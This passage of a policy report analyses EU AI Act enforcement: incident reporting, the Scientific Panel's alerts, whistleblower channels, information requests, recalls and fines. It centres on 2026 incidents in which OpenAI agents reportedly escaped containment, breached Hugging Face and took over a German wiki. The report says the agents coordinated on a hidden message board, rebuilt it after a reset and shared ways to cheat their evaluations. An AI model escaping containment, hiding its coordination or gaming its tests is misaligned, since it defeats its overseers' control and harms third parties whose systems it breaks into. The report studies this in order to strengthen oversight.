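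In the wiki incident, by contrast, the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm, according to TNW. The agents filled a neglected website with messages, which its operator would have to clean up. This is a nuisance and perhaps an offence under national law, but it is hard to call serious harm to property. OpenAI called the incident a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. On 16 September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting them.

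The location of the harm may also matter. Article 55 does not limit reports to incidents in the EU, but the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches affected any organisations based there. If all three of Anthropic's targets were outside the EU, Anthropic could argue that the incident had no effect on the market the Act protects.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the Hugging Face breach. Any report on that breach was therefore due before the Commission could punish a company for not sending one. If OpenAI learned of the wiki in late July or August, a report on it would have been due around the time enforcement began, or later. Of the three cases, the wiki is the weakest on harm, but it may be the first in which a missing report could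 have led to a fine.

No court has ruled on any of this, and the Commission has not published a reasoned interpretation of Article 2(8) that covers escapes. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies must report incidents from testing before release, whether in the Code, in guidance on Article 55 or through a separate mechanism. Clarification is most needed for tests that involve only unreleased models and no product like Sol. The strongest argument for a duty to report would not apply to such tests, even though the victim and the damage could be the same.

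### How much warning did the AI Office get?

The table sets out what is known about the timing of each case.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | First half of July | Unclear, public by 31 July | About May to June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Unclear | OpenAI staff, if Reuters' sources are right; otherwise outside researchers |
| When the company knew | By 21 July; it knew of the internal message board before the breach | Unclear | Weeks before 4 September |
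| When the AI Office knew | Before 21 July, according to a Commission official | Before the public, according to the same official | By 7 September; sources conflict on a formal report |
| When the public learned | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | By 31 July | By 4 September |

There is no sign that the AI Office was warned before any of the incidents. A report about harm can only come after the harm, so it can give early warning only of later incidents. OpenAI's agents were using RubyGems in May and the wiki in May and June, and the Hugging Face breach followed in July. On the wiki, agents were already sharing ways to cheat in their evaluations, much as the models did before they attacked Hugging Face. If the Office had known about the wiki in early June, it would have had about a month before the breach to ask OpenAI how it was containing its models.

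No deadline could have produced that report, because there is no evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki in June. Its monitoring also missed the internal message board for about two months, until staff found it by chance. Some of the models' written reasoning apparently showed that they recognised their actions as illegitimate, but Küsters explains that OpenAI would have had to find those passages among millions of runs without raising too many false alarms. Cutting the Code's reporting deadline for cyberattacks from five days to two would gain three days at most, while the delay in detection lasted weeks.

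The message board was a better opportunity for early warning, because OpenAI knew about it before the breach. Under the Code, the company should have considered whether the discovery undermined its reasons for judging the risks acceptable and, if so, updated its report to the Office. Whether OpenAI did this is not public. Even an immediate report might have left little time to act, because the models rebuilt the board within two days of the reset. It is not known how long after that the break-in began.

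After July, the Office could have learned more from OpenAI than it apparently did. The Hugging Face breach had made the coordination of agents an obvious concern, and OpenAI knew of a second example for weeks before it became public. If the wiki was not a serious incident, OpenAI had no clear duty to tell the Office about it. Küsters proposes a model from aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in ordinary service. Such investigators would not depend on a company's view of whether its product was on the market, but someone would still have to tell them that an accident had happened. Outside researchers with no role under the Act made both the wiki and RubyGems incidents public.

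## Who besides the providers can alert the AI Office?

Four groups other than the providers have a formal way to raise a concern with the AI Office: the Scientific Panel of independent experts, companies that build on someone else's model, people who work with a provider, and the general public. Only the panel can send a formal warning about a danger, known as a qualified alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide how to respond. The other groups can mainly report suspected breaches of the law. Independent researchers, who made the wiki and RubyGems incidents public, have no channel of their own.

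### What the panel can warn about

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the panel send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model.

The first ground covers any general-purpose model, even one trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. The panel has to name a particular model and a particular danger. For example, it could warn that a free, downloadable model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, but a general concern that AI is advancing too fast would not qualify. The second ground does not require the panel to identify a danger. If a company had quietly trained a model as capable as the best ones, an alert could lead the Commission to designate that model as posing systemic risk.

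An alert must give a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, but not proof. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its powers to demand information, test the model or order changes, but it does not have to. It can also use these powers without an alert, but an alert adds the panel's backing and a deadline.

### From suspicion to decision

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the procedure for alerts. Any members of the panel may start preparing an alert at any time without the Commission's permission. The support they need depends on the step in the procedure.

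| Step | Support needed in a panel of 60 |
|---|---|
| Prepare an alert | Any members, on their own initiative |
| Ask for a hearing with outside experts and other interested parties | 3 members |
| Ask the AI Office to obtain information from a provider | 20 members (one third) |
| Issue an alert | 31 members (a simple majority) |

The panel sends the alert through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw the alert there. The AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to take measures under Articles 91 to 93, which range from a request for information to an order to withdraw the model. If it takes none, it must close the alert. If it takes measures, three panel members advise the Commission on them.

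The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete. The Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask.

The regulation also does not require the Office to explain why it has closed an alert. This is surprising, because the Office must give reasons when it refuses to obtain information for the panel, and must report regularly to the AI Board on such requests. The Board learns of an alert before the Commission acts on it, but might never hear of one that the Office closed. ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, raised the issue of transparency in these decisions in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, while the regulation was still a draft.

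### When the provider holds the evidence

An expert may suspect a danger but be unable to confirm it, because only the provider has the test results. The panel cannot demand documents from a provider itself, but if 20 members agree, it can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand them. The panel must show that it needs the information for its task and is asking for no more than the task requires. The Office has two weeks to decide, and may refuse if, taking trade secrets into account, it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

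These rules fit poorly with alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. Only a rapporteur, the member leading a task, can make the request, and the Commission decides whether to appoint one. Members who have just started work on an alert may have no rapporteur. If the Office does obtain the documents, only the rapporteur and the appointed contributors, normally three people in all, may read them. Most of the 31 members who must support the alert would have to rely on their colleagues' account of them.

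The process can also be slow. Suppose a biologist on the panel sees hints in published results that a new model could help someone produce a dangerous virus. Finding 20 supporters takes a week, and the Office takes two weeks to approve the request. The provider has three weeks to answer, the rapporteur spends ten days reading the documents and drafting an alert, and the vote takes another week. The Office then has two weeks to decide on the alert. About ten weeks pass between the first suspicion and a decision, even though the Office meets both of its deadlines and asks for no further information.

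The panel would often do better to send an alert before requesting evidence, because the Act requires only a reason to suspect, and the Commission can then obtain the documents itself. However, 31 members would have to support an alert based on a suspicion they could not check, while only 20 are needed to request the evidence.

A hearing is another way to gather evidence, and outside researchers could take part. But the secretariat must publish the conclusions and a list of participants, so a hearing would be a poor place to discuss trade secrets or a flaw that attackers could use.

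### The members and their independence

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. Most are academics, and others come from independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Their fields include testing models' capabilities, cyber offence and measuring compute. The Commission's list includes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal to measure high-impact capabilities with benchmarks.

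At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country may have more than three. Eleven members come from elsewhere, including the United States, Canada and China. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the University of Cambridge. The panel also includes two other members of the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and two former members of the Centre.

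During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the secretariat publishes the declarations. Former employees of AI companies may join, which is sensible because they know how the companies test their models. ICCL wanted any declared conflict of interest to disqualify an expert. The final regulation instead lets the Commission consider possible conflicts when it assigns each task.

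The panel is less independent of the AI Office. Its members may not take instructions from anyone, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, but the Office and the Joint Research Centre run its secretariat, which must agree to its rules of procedure. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the Office has requested, so they are not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative. As enforcement began, the European Commission also announced that Alessandro Abate had become the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, and he was still on the panel's list in November. These arrangements don't prevent the panel from sending an alert, but they could discourage one that would embarrass the Office, for example by pointing out a dangerous model that its staff had overlooked.

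### The panel's work so far

In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the expert panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began. Applications to join the panel closed on 14 September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until June 2026, only two months before those powers began.

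The panel held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. On 9 October 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of models. It also discussed monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build more capable AI). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, took part. The same day, The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) quoted her as saying that Europe was "well equipped" for the safety of very capable models.

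The panel then contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November it met in person for the first time, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics for future work. Nearly six months after the panel's appointment, members were still discussing what their initial work should cover on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

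There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert. It may have sent one confidentially, because the regulation does not specifically require the secretariat to publish alerts. The panel had little reason to send one about the summer's incidents, since the Office already knew of them and was questioning the companies. An alert would be more useful for a danger the Office had missed.

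The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publicly warned about the Hugging Face breach, though it has no powers over AI companies. The General Assembly established this separate body of 40 experts, which Bengio co-chairs. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published on 21 September, pointed to a neglect of basic cybersecurity practices and concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee human control of more capable agents. Other companies running similar tests could read this and check their own safeguards. But the assessment appeared two months after the breach, and no authority had a duty to respond.

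### Is a majority of 31 too high?

There are good reasons to require broad support. The regulation's preamble mentions that an alert could have consequences for the provider. A false alert could harm a company's reputation, and it would take up the Office's scarce staff time. Shortly before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. If any three members could send an alert, the Office might receive so many that it stopped taking them seriously. A warning from 31 experts would be much harder to dismiss. The Future of Life Institute also recommended a simple majority, and noted that experts from the EU and its partner countries would then keep the deciding vote on an international panel.

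But the rule requires a majority of all members, not of those who vote, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If only 40 of the 60 members take part, the 31 votes needed are 78% of the participants. The panel's rules of procedure could ease this with a silence procedure, under which members who do not object count as agreeing. Differences in expertise are a harder problem. If a biological danger were obvious to six specialists but unclear to everyone else, the six would have to persuade 25 colleagues from other fields.

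The threshold seems too high for what an alert does. An alert does not punish a provider or force it to change its model, and the Office can close a weak one after two weeks. Missing a real danger could do far more harm than examining a false alarm. For urgent cases, the 20 votes needed for an information request would be a more reasonable threshold. Members can also warn the Office informally without a vote, but then the Office has no deadline and can choose not to pursue the warning.

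### Is two weeks the right deadline?

The deadline prevents the Office from leaving an alert unanswered for months while people use the model. Two weeks is too short to test a model thoroughly, but the Office only has to decide whether to begin, and its first step can be a request for information. A busy unit might close a difficult alert too quickly, or send a few superficial questions to meet the deadline. Having to explain its decision to the panel would make both less likely.

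Two weeks is too long for the Office to decide on an alert in an emergency. OpenAI's models were in Hugging Face's systems for about four days, so an alert sent on the first day could have stopped being useful before the Office had to decide on it. The regulation has no faster procedure for emergencies. The Office can act on the first day, but it can also postpone the deadline by asking for more information. Limiting these requests would make the deadline more dependable without forcing the Office to act on poor evidence.

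### Complaints from companies that build on a model

The remaining channels differ in who can use them and what they can report.

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 89(2) | Companies that build AI systems on another provider's model | Breaches of the duties for general-purpose models | No |
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Breaches involving general-purpose models, or AI systems the Office supervises | Yes, if they wish |
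| Complaint Tool | Anyone | Breaches involving AI systems the Office supervises, but not the duties for models | No |

Companies that build on a model may notice its failures before other outsiders do. A firm selling a customer-service agent might find that an update made the underlying model ignore its restrictions. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets such a firm complain that the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. The firm must show that it builds on the model and give enough information for the Commission to assess the claim.

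The Commission promises confidentiality but sets no deadline for its answer. The complainant must also identify itself, and a small firm may hesitate to accuse a supplier on which its whole product depends. The channel covers only models on the EU market. It is also only for breaches of the law, so a firm that has found a dangerous ability must explain which duty the provider has broken. For a systemic-risk model, the firm could argue that the provider failed to assess the risk properly. Providers of other models have no such duty, so the firm might have no valid complaint.

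### Whistleblowers

Employees are better placed than anyone outside the company to warn the AI Office before a model's release, because they can see internal tests. The AI Office opened a channel for them in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them report anonymously and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can also use it, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

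OpenAI staff knew about the company's internal message board before the Hugging Face breach, so one of them could have told the Office while there was still some time to prevent the breach. Employees who knew about the German wiki spoke to Reuters in September. It is not publicly known whether anyone used the Office's tool in either case.

Legal protection came later than the tool. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for protection against retaliation under the EU's Whistleblower Directive. The directive prohibits employers from dismissing or demoting people for reporting a breach, and an employer that penalises someone who has reported one must prove that it had another reason. Before that date, employees had this protection only if the breach also fell under another EU law that the directive covered, according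 to AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers.

Many employees of the leading AI companies work in the United States, where the directive may not protect them. AIWI says that American insiders may qualify for whistleblower protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, but advises them to see a lawyer first. An engineer in San Francisco might therefore have to rely on anonymity, which is hard to keep when only a few people know about an incident.

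### The public and independent researchers

Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but only to report breaches involving AI systems that the Office supervises. A user could complain that a company's chatbot failed to disclose that it was an AI. The tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so the same user could not complain that the company had failed to assess the risks of the underlying model.

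This leaves out some of the people with the best evidence. Neither Hugging Face nor the operator of the German wiki could use the tool to complain that OpenAI had failed to contain its models. They could complain under Article 89(2) only if they built an AI system on an OpenAI model. A practical argument for the restriction is that hundreds of millions of people use these models, and most of their complaints would contain no evidence of systemic risk. The Office could avoid that problem by opening a separate channel for victims of an incident and researchers with technical evidence.

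The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including the research organisation METR, to help spot signs that models might escape human oversight. Other outside researchers have to attract attention publicly. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter in which three research and advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to enforce the rules fully and to build the capacity to check what providers report about their own models.

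An open letter can influence policy but is a poor way to report a specific danger. A researcher who discovered another hijacked website could write to the AI Office or take the evidence to a member of the Scientific Panel. The Office would have to decide on the evidence within two weeks only if 31 panel members adopted it as an alert.

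## How does the AI Office demand information, order changes and impose fines?

When an alert, complaint or incident report raises a concern about a model, the AI Office usually first talks to the provider. If that is not enough, the Commission can demand information, order changes, take the model off the market and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By 5 December 2026, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies. As far as is publicly known, it had not ordered a measure, opened proceedings or imposed a fine.

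| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | At any time | Answer, or decline without a fine |
| Structured dialogue | Before a request for information or a measure, if the Office chooses | Explain itself or offer commitments |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | Ask for more time, but it must answer |
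| Measure (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate"; some measures require an evaluation of the model first | Respond beforehand, offer commitments, go to court |
| Interim measure | When there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Respond, if necessary afterwards, and go to court |
| Fine (Article 101) | When it finds an intentional or negligent breach | See the file, reply to preliminary findings, go to court |

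Christoph says the Act's powers are designed to escalate in sequence, but the Commission can skip most of the steps. It could send a formal request to a company it had never spoken to, or order a measure without first holding a structured dialogue.

### Dialogue

The Office can begin an informal technical compliance dialogue without suspecting a breach. Refusing to take part is not a ground for a fine, but a provider that refuses may soon receive a formal demand for the same information.

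The Act lets the Office choose whether to hold a structured dialogue, so providers have no right to one. The dialogue is a formal step, although the Act does not prescribe how the Office must conduct it. Inviting a provider to a dialogue restarts the period within which the Commission can impose a fine. If, during the dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

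### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must prepare under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act. It does not have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

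The Commission sets the deadline case by case. Under the detailed procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a provider may ask for an extension before the deadline passes. The Commission must then consider whether the provider has given good reasons and whether the delay would harm the investigation.

A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot compel a company to admit a breach. The same limit probably applies to requests to AI companies. OpenAI, for example, would have to hand over its logs of an incident but would not have to agree that the incident broke the law.

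#### What is a "simple request for information"?

The Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The phrase comes from other areas of EU law. In competition cases, the Commission can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for giving a false answer. If the Commission asks by decision, the company must answer, and the Commission can also fine it for staying silent.

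The AI Act does not make this distinction. Under Article 91 there is only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request and for answering it badly. Taken literally, even a "simple" request is therefore binding. Virkkunen took the same view before the powers began. Agence Europe reported her as saying that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August 2026.

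Some evidence supports a softer reading. Article 91 requires a request to warn the provider about fines for wrong answers, but not about fines for failing to answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described a two-step procedure in which the Commission sends a second request if a company does not answer the first, and can fine the company if it ignores that one too.

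The text of the Act favours the stricter reading, and the second request is probably a matter of practice. A court would be more likely to uphold a fine if the company had received a clear warning first. The difference is small for a provider, which would only gain some time by ignoring the first request, but that delay could matter if the Office needed the information to prevent harm.

#### Fines for wrong answers

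Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if it has otherwise complied with the Act. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own".

The Commission could fine a company for answering an information request incompletely, without deciding whether the company had a duty to report what it left out as a serious incident. For example, the Commission might ask a company to list every case in which its models gained access to outside systems, and the company might omit one that its safety team knew about. The answer would be incomplete even if the company had no duty to report that case, perhaps because nobody suffered harm.

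If nobody at the company knew about the case because its monitoring had missed it, the Commission would have to show negligence. A company that had searched its records carefully would have a good defence. Even if the Office drafts its request well, the provider cannot disclose what it has not detected.

The Commission can impose the same maximum fine for a misleading answer as for failing to control a dangerous model. Under the Digital Services Act, fines are capped at 1% of turnover for misleading answers and 6% for breaches of the main duties. The AI Act therefore gives companies a comparatively strong reason to answer accurately.

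The AI Act gives providers less reason to answer promptly than the Digital Services Act does. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can impose a penalty for each day that a company fails to comply with a binding demand. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions such periodic payments when explaining how to set the amount, but no provision in the article creates them or sets a rate. The Commission may therefore be limited to a single fine, however long the provider delays, although it can consider the length of the delay when setting the fine.

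### Ordering changes to a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure. Despite the word, it can fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission can require a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and EU representatives
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk
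- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The first measure does not cover Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. If a provider's risk assessment is plainly inadequate, the Commission can fine the provider, but apparently must evaluate the model under Article 92 before it can order the provider to add safeguards. That evaluation could take weeks or months, depending on what the Commission wants to test.

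Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a recall, so the most drastic measure seems to have the fewest conditions. A court would probably correct this by applying the principle of proportionality, which forbids the Commission from imposing a heavier burden than necessary. If safeguards could solve the problem, a recall would be hard to defend. The Commission might still restrict one feature, such as a model's ability to act on the internet, without first evaluating the whole model.

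Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. RGPD's *Article 94* explains that providers must be able to learn of procedures that affect them, present their arguments and challenge decisions. The 2019 regulation requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally to give the company at least ten working days to respond before they impose it. In urgent cases, they can act first, but must hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

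#### Binding commitments

A provider can avoid an order by proposing its own solution. For instance, if it offers in a structured dialogue to isolate its test environments from the internet, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This can be quicker than an order because the provider has already agreed to the change and knows how to carry it out.

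The Office risks accepting a weak promise. It can reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments, if the decision to close them relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. But Article 101 does not list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine. The provider could argue that its own promise was not a measure the Commission had "requested". If that argument succeeded, the Commission would have to prove a breach of another provision of the Act.

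### Keeping a model off the market in an emergency

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster, by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include a ban on making a model available on the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence at first sight indicates one.

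This may be the most useful enforcement power for early warning. Suppose an employee sends the Office internal tests showing that a new model can break into hospital networks, and the provider plans to release the model in four days without having assessed this risk. The Commission could order a delay because the provider appears to have breached its duty to assess systemic risks. The Commission would not have to complete its own evaluation first, although it would have to do so before ordering safeguards under Article 93.

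If the company had assessed the model properly and followed every rule, but a new danger emerged, the Commission would struggle to find even an apparent breach. Without one, it would have to rely on its general power to restrict or withdraw a model.

The interim power may also be open to legal challenge. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, which can only set out how to apply the AI Act. Articles 92 and 101 of the Act authorise the Commission to adopt detailed rules on evaluations and on procedures that could lead to a fine, but neither expressly mentions banning a model as an interim measure. By contrast, competition legislation and the Digital Services Act themselves grant the power to order interim measures.

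A provider could therefore ask the EU courts to annul an interim ban because the Commission had exceeded its authority. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model, and that interim measures only let it do so sooner. Both arguments are plausible, and no court has ruled on them. A ban would remain in force during the case unless the court suspended it, so it could prevent harm even if the provider eventually won.

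The implementing regulation does not specify how long an interim ban may last. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's other enforcement powers took effect.

### From proceedings to a fine

The Commission can open formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. It can investigate before opening them, so a company may already have answered several requests for information by then. If the Commission finds no reason for a fine, it must issue a decision closing the case. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must hear that company before closing it.

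Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breach. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, and the Commission does not have to consider anything it receives after the deadline. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence.

The provider can see the documents behind the findings only after it receives the findings. The Commission removes trade secrets from the provider's copies, but normally allows named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the full versions in confidence. The provider generally has no right to see internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel. That may reassure panel members who criticise a powerful company's model, but it makes it harder for the provider to learn who prompted the investigation and why.

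#### How large can a fine be?

The maximum depends on the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

maximum fine = €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher

For a company with a turnover of €400 million, 3% is €12 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. For one with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is 3%, or €600 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

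Article 101 does not set a lower maximum for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined three times that amount, but the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must also take into account any binding commitments the company has made and any commitments under a code of practice.

A fine of €600 million might not deter a company that expects to earn far more by releasing a model a few months before its competitors. Losing access to the EU market could cost that company more than the fine, so the power to restrict a model is probably the stronger deterrent.

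The EU courts can review every aspect of a fine and may cancel, reduce or increase it, so a company that appeals runs some risk of paying more.

#### How long does the Commission have?

The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the breach. If the breach continues, the five years begin when it ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to structured dialogue, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. Time spent in court does not count.

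If a breach ended on 1 March 2027, for instance, the Commission would normally have until 1 March 2032 to impose a fine. A request for information on 1 March 2030 would extend this to 1 March 2035, and further requests could extend it to 1 March 2037 at the latest. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and certain collection steps can restart that period.

These periods let the Commission punish a company for conduct discovered years later, perhaps through a former employee, but they do little to make the Commission act quickly. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X in December 2025, came almost two years after it opened proceedings.

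### How the Commission has used its powers

#### The first requests

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents before its powers began, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to send them. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

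The requests covered two subjects, and the larger group concerned copyright and transparency. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with the copyright rules. The Commission had contacted companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions about copyright.

The other group concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, including by physically protecting their infrastructure. It also asked how much access companies gave to outside evaluators, how they responded to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of models after release. The Commission has not published how many companies received these questions, but Mätzler found that providers of systemic-risk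 models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

The answers to these questions could provide early warning by revealing weak security before anyone exploits it. But the Commission did not send the questions to every leading developer. Virkkunen explained that it had already been in very close dialogue with some. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) likewise reported that the requests had gone mainly to companies outside the informal dialogue. At the time, the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

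#### The threat of a recall

The Commission's public tone hardened after OpenAI admitted in September that its agents had taken over a German wiki. At a press briefing on 11 September, the spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in response to specific incidents.

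Regnier was describing a power the Commission had held since August, and he did not announce a plan to use it. The Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. It would have to establish this before ordering a recall, because it can recall only models on the EU market. The unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face breach might not have met that condition.

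#### Questions about loss of control

In opening remarks to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, Virkkunen gave more detail about the first requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts at the meeting warned that leading laboratories had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might be going unreported.

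Three days later, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) carried an interview in which Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. In Dublin on 14 October, she described the requests as the start of enforcement and said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps".

On 25 November, the European Commission disclosed what it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about loss of control, with the panel's help:

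- in which cases their models had breached containment, including any not yet public
- whether these incidents had affected the EU
- what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

The first question is the most valuable for early warning. The duty to report covers only serious incidents, but the Commission asked about *all* breaches of containment, including those that harmed nobody. If either company left out a case it knew about, the Commission could fine it for an incomplete answer. The question therefore covers many incidents that the companies might not otherwise have disclosed, although the answers reveal only dangers that have already led to a breach.

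The companies might argue that the Commission cannot demand information about tests that are exempt from the Act, but the Commission needs to know what happened in a test before it can judge whether the exemption applies. Both companies have answered anyway. Stanciuc reported in early December that the Commission was assessing their replies, which it has not published.

#### The first formal cases

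The Commission may soon go further by opening the proceedings it is reportedly preparing against both companies. Faisal (2026) noted in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that these would test the Act's rules for general-purpose models in practice for the first time, and that neither company had commented publicly. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

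### Is it right to begin with dialogue?

The European Commission has several good reasons to prefer technical dialogue to its formal powers. An engineer can often explain an unexpected test result in an hour's conversation, while a formal answer may take weeks and pass through several lawyers. A company may also discuss in confidence early research that it would refuse to disclose under a legal demand, especially while the law on testing is unsettled. Voluntary talks can therefore give the Office information it might have no right to demand.

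Dialogue also suits a small regulator. Before the powers began, Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. They have to read and check every reply, so a large round of requests could leave them less time for the most dangerous models. Formal action also carries political risk. The Next Web noted that Donald Trump had threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google in July under its digital competition rules. That risk may make the Commission more cautious about starting a case it could lose, though it is no reason to ignore a breach.

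The case for formal action is that companies can leave things out of informal talks without penalty, and the events of 2026 support it. OpenAI was in close contact with the Commission over the summer, yet according to its employees it knew about the German wiki for weeks before the public did. Euronews reported that the Office also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient.

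The Commission could have asked OpenAI sooner. If it had demanded a list of all containment breaches on 24 August, with two weeks to reply, OpenAI would have had to include the wiki or risk a fine. The answer would have been due on 7 September, three days after Reuters published the story, so the Office would have gained little time. A request on 3 August could have brought the answer more than two weeks before the story. The Commission treated dialogue as a reason not to send a request, which left the companies with the most advanced models under less legal pressure than some smaller competitors.

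Two EU bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, have also advocated strong enforcement, according to the law firm WSGR. Christoph argued that the Office's choices in its first months would determine whether providers treated the Code of Practice as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture.

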